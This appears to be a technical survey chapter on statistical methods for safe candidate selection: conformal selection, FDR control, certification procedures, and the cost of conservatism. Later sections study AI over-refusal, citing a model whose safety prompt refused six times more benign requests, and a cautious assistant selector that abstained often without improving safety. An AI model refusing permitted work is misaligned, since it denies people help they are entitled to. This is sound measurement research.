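A single error probability counts all wrong answers equally, so recommending 75 mg of secukinumab, which breaks a limit, counts the same as recommending a feasible dose that is slightly less useful than the best. Evaluators should therefore report three kinds of error separately: infeasible recommendations, feasible but suboptimal recommendations, and wrong reports that no candidate is feasible. They can compare methods by number of tests only if the methods are held to the same error probability, and by error rate only if the methods have the same test budget.

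When a search has to be safe, the number of violations is more informative than the rate. Retesting the safe starting point lowers the rate without undoing any harm, and a permitted rate of 30% allows 15 unsafe tests out of 50. The feasibility ratio for each batch can show when the violations happened.

The shortfall is easy to understate. In the example with the unsafe gap, the search ends almost exactly at the best utility it could have reached safely from x = 2, so an evaluator who used that utility as the standard would report a shortfall near zero instead of 0.6. Wang and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier safe-search methods have no stopping rule that guarantees they have found the best value.

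## Statistical guarantees for the selected candidates

A chemist with 2,000 new molecules may be able to test only a handful, but often has records of older molecules, each with a prediction and a measured result. Statisticians call such records *calibration data*. They show how often molecules with high predictions were infeasible, so the chemist can use them to limit the infeasible share of a selected set. Unlike a safety margin based on the normal distribution, this limit does not depend on how the prediction errors are distributed.

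### The false discovery rate

As a formula, the *false discovery rate* (FDR), or expected infeasible share of a selected set, is

FDR = E[number of infeasible candidates selected / max(1, number selected)].

The "max" makes the infeasible share zero when the set is empty. For a non-empty set, the share is 1 minus the feasibility rate per choice. Over many runs the two measures can differ, because the FDR includes the zeros from empty sets. If a method returns nothing in 60% of runs, and on average 25% of its choices are infeasible in the other runs, its FDR is 10%.

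An error rate for individual predictions does not limit the FDR. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show this with molecules that laboratories had tested for activity against HIV. Only 3% were active, which here plays the role of "feasible". Jin and Candès applied *conformal prediction*, which uses calibration data to turn each prediction into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. (An online version of it limits unsafe tests in the search method of Zhang, Park and Simeone.)

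With that probability set to 90%, the sets were right for about 90% of all molecules. But among the molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80% were inactive. The method gave such a set to about 10% of the pool, and only 3% of the pool was active, so at least 70% of these molecules had to be inactive. Even at 99%, more than 35% of the molecules with such a set were inactive.

### Conformal selection

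Jin and Candès propose *conformal selection*, which controls the FDR directly. In the version they recommend, leaving aside random tie-breaking, the steps are:

1. Train a model on separate data to score how likely a candidate is to be feasible.
2. Score n calibration cases, whose true feasibility is known, and the m new candidates.
3. For each new candidate, count the infeasible calibration cases that score at least as high. Its p-value is (1 + count) / (n + 1).
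4. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the one at rank k with qk/m, where q is the chosen limit on the FDR. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than qk/m, and select every candidate up to that rank.

The fourth step is the *Benjamini–Hochberg rule*, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once. A small p-value means that few infeasible calibration cases scored as well as the candidate.

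Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, five new candidates and a limit of 10%.

| Rank | Infeasible calibration cases scoring at least as high | p-value | Cut-off at this rank | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 59 | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |

The rule selects three candidates. It selects every candidate up to the last rank whose p-value meets its cut-off, so if the first p-value were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the rule would still select all three, even though 0.03 is above the first cut-off of 0.02.

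The 10% limit comes from a property of the p-values. The probability that a new candidate is infeasible and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Among five candidates, the expected number that are infeasible with a p-value of at most 0.06 is therefore at most 0.3. The rule selected three, and 0.3 / 3 is 10%. This is only a sketch, because the cut-off depends on the data, but Jin and Candès prove that the FDR stays within the limit if the calibration cases and new candidates are independent draws from the same population. The guarantee does not require accurate scores, though poor scores usually lead to a smaller selection.

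The *Bonferroni correction* is stricter and limits the chance of selecting even one infeasible candidate. It selects only candidates whose p-values are at most q/m, which is 0.02 in the example, so it would select only the first candidate. On the HIV data, conformal selection found a much larger share of the active molecules than Bonferroni did at the same limits.

### Too few calibration cases

With only nine calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. With five candidates and a 10% limit, only the fifth rank's cut-off is that high, so the rule selects either all five candidates or none. It selects all five only if each one outscores every infeasible calibration case, so it usually selects none. The version with random tie-breaking can produce smaller p-values, but only through a lucky random draw.

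Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates how large a selection has to be. Choi's formula is for a variant that compares candidates only with the k infeasible calibration cases and divides by k + 1 instead of n + 1. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(k + 1), and any non-empty selection must contain at least

m / (q(k + 1))

candidates. With 2,000 new molecules, a 10% limit and 199 infeasible calibration cases, the method selects either nothing or at least 100 molecules.

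If only 30 of the 2,000 molecules are feasible, every non-empty selection is at least 70% infeasible. The FDR can still be within 10%, because the method returns an empty set in most runs. Choi's bound implies that the method selects any molecules in at most 14% of runs.

Selecting a single candidate requires far more calibration data. This variant needs at least 2,559 infeasible calibration cases to be able to select just one of 256 answers at a 10% limit.

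### What the guarantee leaves out

An FDR limit applies to the selected set as a whole, so it is not guaranteed to hold if the chooser then takes only the candidate with the highest utility score. In the example with three selected candidates, an FDR of 10% allows one of the three to be infeasible in 30% of runs. If candidates with higher utility tend to be less safe, the infeasible one could rank first each time, and the chooser's pick would be infeasible in 30% of runs. The same problem arises when the chooser takes a smaller subset by utility, as in the earlier pool of 1,000 candidates.

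The guarantee also requires calibration data that resemble the new candidates. It does not cover 256 answers to one new prompt when the calibration answers came from many older prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to share their faults. It also fails if the chooser sets the safety threshold after looking at the calibration data. If a classifier supplied the calibration labels, the method limits only the share of candidates that the classifier would label infeasible.

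A developer can avoid the problems of re-ranking and shared prompts by treating each prompt as one case. The selector filters and ranks answers for each of several thousand past prompts, and people label the single answer it returns for each, which gives the calibration data. For a batch of new prompts, the selector again returns one answer each, and the developer uses conformal selection to choose which of them to release. The old and new answers went through the same ranking, so the guarantee applies to the released answers as long as the new prompts resemble the old ones.

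### Average and high-probability guarantees

The FDR is an average over repeated runs, each with new calibration data and new candidates. An FDR of 10% can mean that 10% of the selected candidates are infeasible in every run, or that all of them are feasible in 80% of runs and half are infeasible in the other 20%.

Under a *high-probability guarantee*, the infeasible share is at most α in all but a fraction δ of runs. If α and δ are both 10%, this guarantee neither implies an FDR limit of 10% nor follows from one. The share could reach 100% in the remaining tenth of runs, which would make the average as high as 19%. An FDR limit of 10% allows up to a 50% chance that a particular selection is at least 20% infeasible.

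A company that screens a new batch of molecules every week with fresh calibration data can reasonably rely on a guarantee that holds on average, since good weeks offset bad ones. If it instead calibrates a filter once and uses it for a year, it needs a high-probability guarantee, because an unlucky calibration would affect every choice that year.

### Bounds for every cut-off

Analysts often want to adjust the limit on the infeasible share after seeing how many candidates the method selects. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) show why this is a mistake with ordinary conformal selection. In their test, an analyst started with a 5% limit and raised it by 5 percentage points at a time until the method selected at least 5% of the pool. The true infeasible share among the selected candidates was higher than the final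 limit.

Their solution is a high-probability bound that holds at every cut-off simultaneously. If old and new cases come from the same population, every ordering of them is equally likely, so a computer can simulate how the p-values would vary by chance:

1. Simulate many random orderings of the calibration cases and new candidates. For each, count how many new candidates would have a p-value at or below each possible cut-off.
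2. Draw a curve that at least 90% of the simulated counts never cross at any cut-off.
3. Choose any cut-off for the real data. Divide the height of the curve there by the number of candidates selected.

If the curve is at 8 where the method selects 100 candidates, then with 90% confidence at most 8% of them are infeasible. This confidence applies to the whole curve at once, so the analyst can try every cut-off before choosing one.

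Song and colleagues tested the bound on DAVIS, a dataset of binding strengths for 30,060 drug–target pairs. The bound stayed above the true infeasible share at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs, close to the intended 90. But a bound that holds for all cut-offs is usually looser than necessary at the one the analyst chooses.

This kind of bound also gives some protection after re-ranking. If at most 8 of 100 selected candidates are infeasible, then any 20 of them include at most 8 infeasible ones, or 40%. But the eight most useful candidates could all be infeasible.

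### Limits chosen after seeing the results

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, instead offer the chooser a series of sets of different sizes, each with an estimate of its infeasible share. A laboratory with room for 50 tests can look at the whole series and pick the set with the lowest estimate among those with at least 50 candidates.

The method replaces p-values with *e-values*, which increase with the strength of the evidence that a candidate is feasible. An e-value cannot be negative, and its average is at most 1 if it is counted as zero whenever the candidate is feasible. If a set contains r of the m candidates and its smallest e-value is e, the estimated share of infeasible candidates in the set is m / (re).

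Each infeasible candidate in the set adds 1/r to the true share. Dividing 1/r by the estimate gives e/m, which is no larger than that candidate's own e-value divided by m. The sum of these bounds over all the infeasible candidates averages at most 1, so the ratio of the true share to the estimated share does too, however the chooser picked the set.

The same argument applies to a subset chosen by utility, but the estimated infeasible share rises as the subset shrinks. With 100 candidates, a subset of 20 whose e-values are all at least 50 has an estimated infeasible share of at most 10%. Keeping only the five most useful of these can raise the estimate to 40%.

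Zhu and Simeone's guarantee limits the average ratio of the true infeasible share to its estimate, which is only approximately the same as limiting the FDR. Suppose that in half of all runs the estimate is 10% and no candidate is infeasible, while in the other half the estimate is 50% and every candidate is infeasible. The ratio is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it averages 1 and satisfies the guarantee. But the true infeasible share averages 50%, while the estimate averages 30%.

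### Several conditions at once

Drug developers often want a property, such as a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat instead of water, to be within a range. Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025) show in *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* that running conformal selection separately for the lower and upper limits, then keeping the candidates that pass both, can push the FDR above its limit.

Suppose one test selects 100 candidates as above the lower limit, another selects 100 as below the upper limit, and 10 candidates in each selection are errors. The errors in the first selection are actually below the lower limit, so they easily pass the test for the upper limit. Likewise, the errors in the second easily pass the test for the lower limit. If only 40 candidates pass both tests, all 20 errors could be among them, and half of the final set would be infeasible.

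Hao and colleagues instead give each candidate one score, based on how far its predicted value is from the nearer limit, and run a single selection. In a simulation with a 30% limit on the infeasible share, their method had a share of 28.7%, while the alternatives they tested either exceeded the limit, at 37.7%, or fell well below it, at 20.1%. Someone who needs to limit several kinds of harm can use the same idea by labelling a calibration case feasible only if it meets every limit.

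### When failures become more common

Old records often contain a larger share of successes than a new pool, because chemists tend to test the molecules they consider promising. Choi shows that this difference can invalidate the FDR limit even when infeasible candidates get the same range of scores as before.

Suppose 20% of the calibration cases and 80% of the new pool are infeasible. The median infeasible candidate scores below half of the infeasible calibration cases. That half is 10% of the calibration sample, so the candidate's p-value is about 0.10, and half of all infeasible candidates have a p-value of 0.10 or less. They would make up 10% of all candidates in the old population, but they make up 40% of the new pool. Choi proves that with large samples, a nominal limit of 10% can produce an FDR approaching 40% in this case.

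Comparing candidates only with the infeasible calibration cases removes this problem. The typical infeasible candidate then has a p-value of about 0.50, whatever the share of failures in the old data. However, this leaves fewer cases to compare with. If 199 cases in a sample of 999 are infeasible, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/1,000 to 1/200.

Neither version is reliable if new infeasible candidates score higher than old ones did. Choi constructs an extreme example with 2,000 candidates, 80% of them infeasible, and 999 infeasible calibration cases. If 1.5% of the infeasible candidates outscore everything in the calibration data, and the feasible ones all score badly, the FDR is at least 82% at a nominal limit of 10%. The rule needs 20 candidates with the smallest possible p-value to select anything, and the pool contains an average of 24 of these high-scoring infeasible candidates.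 A new language model or molecule generator could cause this kind of shift, since its failures may differ from those in the records.

Choi proposes labeling a random sample of the new pool and calibrating only on that. This works even if the new pool doesn't resemble the old data, but a small sample again means that any selection must be large. With 100 labels and a 10% limit, the method must select at least 199 of another 2,000 candidates or none. The developer also has to choose the calibration method in advance, because the guarantee doesn't hold if they try several and keep the one that selects the most.

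### Testing a proposal on held-out data

Conformal selection picks candidates from a batch. Another family of methods tests a complete proposal, such as a cut-off for a filter or a policy for all future cases, and returns nothing if the proposal fails. *Seldonian algorithms*, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, are a well-known example. The user specifies which behaviour is unacceptable and how often the algorithm may wrongly return a solution that shows it. A common design has these steps:

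1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a useful proposal that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the proposal's harm.
4. Return the proposal if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report "no solution found".

For example, suppose a policy is allowed to cause violations in at most 10% of cases, and the developer tests it on 100 held-out cases at 95% confidence. The policy passes if it causes four violations or fewer. A policy with a true violation rate of 10% passes only 2.4% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5% passes 44% of the time, even though it is well within the limit. With 400 cases, the second policy would pass about 98% of the time.

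The guarantee covers one proposed policy. Testing policies one after another until one passes makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass by luck, as retesting candidates does.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn-then-Test* lets a developer try several cut-offs without weakening the guarantee. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use it to select safe recordings for training a simulated robot. They first train a model to score each recording for safety, then set a limit α on the unsafe share of the selected recordings and a limit δ on the chance of a wrong certificate. The remaining steps are:

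1. List possible cut-offs from strictest to loosest. The strictest keeps the top 15% of recordings, and the loosest keeps the top 70%.
2. Label 200 random recordings as safe or unsafe.
3. Starting with the strictest cut-off, test whether the labels rule out an unsafe share above α, allowing a probability of error of at most δ.
4. If they do, move to the next cut-off. Stop at the first failure and return the last cut-off that passed. If the first one fails, issue no certificate.

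The procedure can return a bad cut-off only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ. It therefore needs no correction for the number of cut-offs on the list.

About 30 of the 200 labelled recordings are above the strictest cut-off. With α at 25% and δ at 10%, as in the main experiments, the guarantee allows at most four of these 30 to be unsafe if the pool is large. The unsafe share among them therefore has to be about 13% or less, well below the 25% limit.

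Haroon and Fleming issued certificates on four of 15 tasks. They tried other limits on nine tasks, and issued certificates on none of them at a 5% limit and on eight at a 40% limit. More labels did not help when no cut-off was good enough.

The certificate covers only the recordings, not the robot trained on them. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, within the 25% limit, but the trained robot's average cost was 58.9, nearly three times the permitted 20. A developer has to test the robot to limit its violations.

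### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting the data leaves less for choosing a candidate and less for testing it. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) avoid the split in a study of which users a technology company should send text messages to. They chose among 2,949 possible policies using about 13,000 records. The chosen policy had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%.

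SNPL calculates a cautious estimate of how well each policy meets the limits, adds random noise to it, and shortlists the policies that still seem good enough. The noise keeps any single record from having much influence on the shortlist, which limits how closely the shortlist can fit chance patterns in the data. SNPL then tests the shortlisted policies on the same records with slightly wider confidence bounds. It returns the passing policy with the highest estimated retention, or the company's existing policy if none passes.

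Cho and colleagues simulated experiments of different sizes by resampling the records. In 99.3% of runs with 12,000 records, SNPL found a new policy that passed. Data splitting and a Bonferroni correction over all the policies did so in at most 34%. None of the methods returned a policy that broke a limit.

SNPL's advantage over the Bonferroni method depends on the problem. On artificial data with clearer differences between policies, the Bonferroni method found a passing policy in 54% of runs with 2,500 policies, compared with 20% for SNPL. Cho and colleagues also tested versions whose guarantees hold only for large samples. When one data-splitting version had 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies it returned broke a limit.

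### How often there is no solution

An algorithm that always reports "no solution found" satisfies all of these guarantees, so evaluators also have to report how often a method returns a solution. This rate affects how much a user can trust a result. Haroon and Fleming's guarantee limits the probability that the procedure issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong. If the procedure rarely issues certificates, the probability that an issued certificate is wrong can be much higher.

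If δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate in 80% of runs, at most 12.5% of certificates are wrong. If it issues one in only 20% of runs, up to half could be wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the calibration 2,000 times with different random labels. On the Ant task, the procedure issued a certificate in less than 1% of runs, and every one was wrong. This did not break the guarantee, which limits wrong certificates as a share of all runs. Haroon and Fleming derive a formula for estimating the certification rate from the same 200 labels, so developers can publish that rate with the certificate.

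Evaluators also need to measure what happens after a refusal. SNPL falls back on the existing policy, which meets the limits because they are defined relative to it. The existing policy might not meet an absolute limit on harm. Haroon and Fleming's method falls back on an uncertified selection of recordings. Including the tasks where it did so, the trained robots kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, so most of the 11 refusals came on tasks where the resulting robot was safe.

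## What conservatism costs

When a selector abstains even though a good, safe candidate was available, it loses more utility than the safety threshold requires. To measure this extra loss, an evaluator has to separate it from the loss caused by the threshold itself.

### Where the utility goes

Suppose that on every task the most useful candidate has a utility of 1.00 and the most useful feasible one has a utility of 0.85. A selector abstains on 10% of tasks and always returns a feasible candidate on the rest, with a mean utility of 0.80. If abstaining counts as zero utility, the selector's mean utility over all tasks is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72.

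| Source of the loss | Calculation | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 1.00 − 0.85 | 0.150 |
| Abstention | 0.10 × 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Weaker choices | 0.90 × (0.85 − 0.80) | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 − 0.72 | 0.280 |

Even a selector with perfect knowledge would lose the 0.15, which only a lower threshold or better candidates can reduce. The other 0.13 includes the cost of conservatism, but it may also include losses from noisy utility scores, which sometimes lead a selector to pick the second-best candidate even when it is not conservative.

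An evaluator who knows the true safety of the test candidates can measure how much utility the safety filter loses by giving the selector those labels and leaving its utility scores unchanged. If the selector then averages 0.83 over all tasks, errors in the utility scores account for 0.02 of the loss and the safety filter for the remaining 0.11. Setting the filter's safety margin to zero shows how much of the 0.11 comes from deliberate caution. Without a margin, the selector will probably make some unsafe choices, and the table needs a separate row for the resulting loss. If the selector violates the threshold on 5% of tasks and those choices score zero, that loss is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425.

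The breakdown also depends on why the selector abstained. Suppose no candidate was feasible on the 10% of tasks where it returned nothing. The best feasible utility then averages 0.765 over all tasks, so the threshold accounts for 0.235 of the lost utility and abstention for none. The total loss is still 0.28, but a less conservative selector could recover at most 0.045 of it.

### The price of robustness

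Bertsimas and Sim gave this trade-off its usual name in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They studied linear optimisation problems in which some numbers in the constraints are uncertain. An older approach protected against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim added a setting, Γ, for how many worst values the solution must withstand at once.

For example, a van may carry up to 1,000 kg of parcels. Each parcel is labelled 10 kg, but its true weight is equally likely to be 9 kg or 11 kg, independently of the others.

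| Overweight parcels allowed for (Γ) | Parcels loaded | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46% |
| 10 | 99 | 16% |
| 20 | 98 | 2% |
| All | 90 | 0% |

Leaving two parcels behind removes almost all of the risk, and removing the remaining risk means leaving eight more. Leaving two is this effective only because the errors are independent and tend to cancel out. If a faulty scale had under-weighed every parcel, 98 parcels would weigh 1,078 kg, and only the full allowance, which leaves ten behind, would keep the van within its limit.

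### Staying close to a trusted baseline

When a system learns by experimenting on real users, caution also slows its learning, because each safe, familiar choice gives it less information. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly shows a user two items, such as two recommendations or two answers from a language model, and observes only which one the user prefers.

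Each item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the highest possible score is one half. At every point in the run, the scores of the better item in each pair shown so far must add up to at least 1 − α times what a trusted baseline item would have earned. The constraint therefore concerns how useful the items are, not whether each one is harmful, and high scores in some rounds can make up for low scores in others.

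The learner keeps a running surplus that may never fall below zero. If α is 0.05 and the baseline scores 0.40, each round requires 0.38, so showing the baseline adds 0.02 to the surplus. Trying a pair with a guaranteed score of only 0.35 would use up 0.03, so a learner with no surplus has to show the baseline twice first. It can still learn in those rounds by pairing the baseline with a little-tested item, because only the better item in a pair counts. As it learns, its guarantees improve and it needs the baseline less often.

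Deb and colleagues measured the cost as *regret*, the gap between the best item's utility and the average utility of the two items shown, summed over 10,000 simulated rounds. They compared each conservative learner with a similar unconstrained learner and with a system that always showed the baseline.

| | Linear utilities | More general utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Total score required, relative to the baseline | 0.95 | 0.98 |
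| Unconstrained learner, early in the run | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Conservative learner, lowest value | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Regret of the conservative learner, relative to the unconstrained one | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Regret of always showing the baseline, relative to the conservative learner | 3.5 | 2.47 |

The unconstrained learners fell short of the required scores only for roughly the first 100 to 190 rounds. Always showing the baseline led to by far the most regret, about five to seven times that of the unconstrained learners, because the baseline never improves. The conservative learners stayed well above the required scores, so some of their extra regret came from being more cautious than necessary.

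For linear utilities, the theoretical limit on the extra regret from conservatism does not grow with the length of the run, so the extra regret becomes relatively smaller over time. But the limit is proportional to 1/α², where α is the permitted shortfall, so halving α quadruples the limit. With general utilities, the conservative learner matched or beat the unconstrained one when α was at least 0.05 or there were only ten items to choose from.

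The scores are averages over 50 runs, which could hide violations in individual runs. Deb and colleagues also tuned the learners to explore in ways that their proofs do not cover, so the safety they observed is not guaranteed.

### Caution that does not improve safety

The conservative learners did gain protection in exchange for the utility they lost. In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, Li (2026) reports a case where caution greatly reduced utility without reducing the number of unsafe choices. This working paper has not been peer reviewed and reports no significance tests.

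Li simulated an office assistant that picks one software tool to read documents, close support tickets or give customers discounts. It can also abstain, for a utility of zero. A success adds 1, minus a deduction for using the tool, and an unsafe outcome, such as closing a ticket without a current approval, subtracts 2. In the noisy version, the approval status the assistant saw was wrong 15% of the time.

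The standard selector uses past records to predict each action's chances of success and of an unsafe outcome. The conservative version acts only if it has at least five past records of the same action in the same kind of situation. It can also lower an action's score when the 48 decision trees behind the prediction disagree, and it abstains if the score is below a cut-off. The table compares both with a simple rule that always uses the most complete tool, which checks approvals and discount limits itself before changing anything.

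| | Standard | Conservative | Most complete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility per task | 0.512 | 0.341 | 0.456 |
| Coverage | 73.1% | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| Successes, as a share of all tasks | 57.8% | 37.8% | 55.9% |
| Unsafe outcomes, as a share of all tasks | 0.50% | 0.62% | 0.00% |
| Unsafe outcomes, as a share of actions taken | 0.68% | 1.41% | 0.00% |

Across five runs of 2,000 tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from about 50 with the standard selector to 62 with the conservative rule, which could easily be chance. A better comparison is with random abstention. If the standard selector had randomly skipped enough tasks to lower its coverage to 43.9%, it would have caused about 30 unsafe outcomes, so by this comparison the conservative rule did worse than abstaining at random.

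The share of tasks on which the assistant acted safely but achieved nothing fell from about 15% to 5%. The actions it still took were therefore more likely to succeed (86% compared with 79%), but also about twice as likely to be unsafe.

Caution lowers the unsafe share of choices only if the choices it removes are unsafe more often than the ones it keeps. Most of the danger here presumably came from outdated approvals, which look exactly like valid ones, so the selector can have plenty of matching records even when an approval is outdated. All 48 trees also receive the same wrong information, so nothing in particular makes their predictions differ, and Li found that disagreement among them did not reliably detect these cases. The requirement for five records mostly ruled out unusual combinations of circumstances, many of them harmless.

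The most complete tool avoids the problem by looking up the real approval just before it acts. Its utility was 0.056 lower than the standard selector's, about a third of the conservative version's loss, and it caused no unsafe outcomes. The check always works in the simulation, but it might not with a real approval system. The tool also cost about twice as much per success as the standard selector.

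In the simulation, even a selector that could try every action in advance and keep the best would have abstained on 39% of tasks, because no worthwhile action was possible. Its utility was 0.579. The standard selector fell short of that by 0.067 and the conservative one by 0.238. The conservative rule reduced utility much more when records were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, it cut utility from 0.462 to 0.117.

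### The least cautious setting that passes

A method can also guard against the right errors but be too cautious, because many standard formulas protect against more than the final choice needs. Lam and Qian point out that most methods for optimising with uncertain constraints are designed to ensure that every solution they would accept is feasible, but the user needs only the chosen solution to be feasible.

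In one of their examples, a plan depends on ten independent, normally distributed quantities, and a weighted sum of them has to stay below a limit with 90% probability. An allowance of 1.28 standard deviations of that sum is enough. A common method instead protects against every combination of the quantities inside a region that contains the outcome with 90% probability. This takes 4.0 standard deviations for ten quantities and 7.9 for fifty, although 1.28 is enough in both cases.

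Lam and Qian choose the amount of caution by testing:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the best solution at each of a range of settings, from no caution to a great deal.
3. Use the second part to estimate how well each solution meets the constraint, and discard those that do not clear the required level by a margin.
4. Return the solution with the best objective value among those that remain.

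The margin now has to cover only the solutions on the list, perhaps 50, regardless of how many quantities the problem involves. One version uses a margin wide enough to cover all 50 simultaneously. A less conservative version uses the ordinary margin for a single solution. The smaller margin is justified with enough data, because solutions at neighbouring settings are almost the same and have almost the same errors.

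In one test, Lam and Qian minimised a cost subject to a condition that had to hold with at least 90% probability. The problem had ten decision variables and 200 data points, and they repeated the test 1,000 times. They wanted the returned solution to be feasible in at least 95% of the repetitions.

| Method | Mean cost (lower is better) | Feasible solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | −3.57 | 100% |
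| Testing, margin for all 50 settings | −4.20 | 98.5% |
| Testing, margin for a single solution | −4.43 | 97.5% |
| Testing, no margin | −5.15 | 76.9% |

The standard formula did worst on cost even though Lam and Qian gave it the true mean and covariance of the data, which the other methods had to estimate. The table also shows that cost rises faster as feasibility approaches 100%. Going from 76.9% to 97.5% feasible adds 0.72 to the cost, or about 0.035 per percentage point. Going from 97.5% to 100% adds another 0.86, or about 0.34 per point, ten times as much.

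For another standard method, the test selected no extra caution. The mean cost was −1.83 with the conventional setting and −2.73 with the tested one. Both settings were feasible every time, so the whole difference was a cost of conservatism.

The less conservative margin can fail when the second part of the data, which is used for checking, is small. In a test of a third method with only 50 points in that part, it produced feasible solutions 85.1% of the time instead of 95%, partly because sometimes no solution on the list was feasible. With 250 points in each part, the rate was 95.6%.

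The same approach works for a selector with a safety margin. The developer runs the selector at several margins, tests the candidate it returns at each one on separate tasks, and keeps the margin whose candidate has the highest utility among those that pass.

### Separate limits on harm and refusal

These methods limit harm and then try to recover utility. A developer can also limit caution. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) does this for a small open model that answers questions about images, setting one limit on the average rate of helping with harmful requests and another on the average rate of refusing benign ones.

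During training, each limit has its own penalty weight. After every step, the weight rises if the measured rate is above the limit and falls if it is below. If the weights settle, they do so where the measured rate equals the limit. If the measurement is too high by b, the true rate then ends up b below the limit.

Han's first attempt went wrong for this reason. The scoring model's estimate of the refusal rate was 18%, but the real rate was about 2%, so b was 0.16. Meeting the 10% limit on refusals would have required a true rate of −6%, so the penalty on refusing kept growing, which worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled training answers, but did not apply the correction to the part of the reward that ranks answers to the same prompt.

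The table shows the results on 1,037 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones that look risky. Another language model judged the answers, and the figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| Original, with a prompt telling it to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |
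| Trained without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Trained with both limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Trained with both limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The safety prompt and the corrected limits left almost the same amount of harm, but the prompt caused about six times as many needless refusals. Reporting only the harm rate would have hidden this difference. The prompt needs no training, though, and the gap was smaller on a broader set of 400 benign questions, where the prompt led to refusals on 7.3% and the trained model refused at most 2%.

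The corrected limits seem to have had a small downside of their own, since refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. With only 100 benign prompts, this is a difference of about three answers, and 4.0% is well within the 10% that the limit allows.

A model can exceed the limit set for it. In tests with a different scoring model, Han set harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, and the harm rates on new prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The 5% limit had not taken full effect when training stopped.

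### Comparing methods fairly

A cautious method and a bold one usually differ in both safety and utility, so comparing them at their default settings mostly shows how their designers chose the defaults. Suppose two selectors answer every task, and each has three settings. Utility is the mean score over all tasks, and a violation scores zero.

| Setting | A: feasible | A: utility | B: feasible | B: utility |
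|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.80 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.77 | 95% | 0.79 |
| Strict | 99% | 0.72 | 99% | 0.65 |

If A's default is "strict" and B's is "medium", A looks safer and B looks more useful, and nobody can say which is the better method. At equal feasibility the answer is clear but depends on the level. B leads by 0.02 at 95%, and A leads by 0.07 at 99%. A fair comparison therefore follows these steps:

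1. Run both methods on validation tasks at every setting, from the boldest to the most cautious.
2. Plot mean utility against the feasibility rate, one curve for each method, and record the coverage at each point.
3. For each method, choose the setting with the highest utility that reaches the required feasibility rate.
4. Fix those settings, run each method once on new tasks, and report both feasibility and utility.

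If one method's curve is above the other's everywhere, that method is better whatever level of safety the user wants. If the curves cross, the evaluator has to report where they cross.

Random abstention is a useful baseline to plot as a third curve. Skipping tasks at random lowers utility in proportion to coverage and leaves the feasibility rate per choice unchanged on average. A cautious setting that doesn't raise this rate hasn't made the choices any safer. In Li's simulation, the conservative version lowered utility and raised the share of unsafe actions from 0.7% to 1.4%. Li recommends that later studies compare methods at the same coverage.

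The last step matters because, when many settings are tried on the same tasks, the best result is partly due to luck. Deb and colleagues tuned their learners on simulated runs that they did not use for the reported results. They also tuned the unconstrained learners separately, which avoids comparing a well-tuned method with a poorly tuned one.

A small test can match methods' feasibility rates only roughly. Over 200 choices, a method with 99% feasibility would average two violations and one with 97% would average six, a difference too small to detect reliably.

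### How cautious to be

A curve shows how much utility is lost at each level of safety, but not which level to choose. For selector A, moving from "medium" to "strict" prevents four violations in every 100 tasks and lowers total utility by 5. The move is worthwhile if the harm from each violation, apart from the utility lost on that task, outweighs the value of 1.25 perfect answers. Most people would readily make the move if a violation meant a serious injury.

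The case for accepting large losses in utility is strongest when harm is irreversible. A developer can correct a system that gives too many poor answers, but a later fix does not help someone the system has already killed or maimed. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit from the extra utility. Estimates of rare, severe harm are usually poor, which is another reason to leave more room for error than the data seem to require.

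Assigning a refusal a utility of zero usually understates its harm. In the secukinumab trial, a 95% safety margin would rule out every dose, including 150 mg. If patients who would have taken that dose then fared as the placebo group did, 34% would respond instead of 46.5%, and 58% would have adverse events instead of 46.5%. With about 47 patients per group, the difference in adverse events could be chance, but there is no sign in the data that withholding the drug would have made these patients safer.

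The last small gains in safety also tend to reduce utility the most, as in Lam and Qian's test. A developer may prevent more harm by putting the same effort into a check aimed at a known cause of violations, like the tool that looks up approvals. But a targeted check does nothing about causes that nobody has thought of, which is the main argument for keeping a general margin as well.

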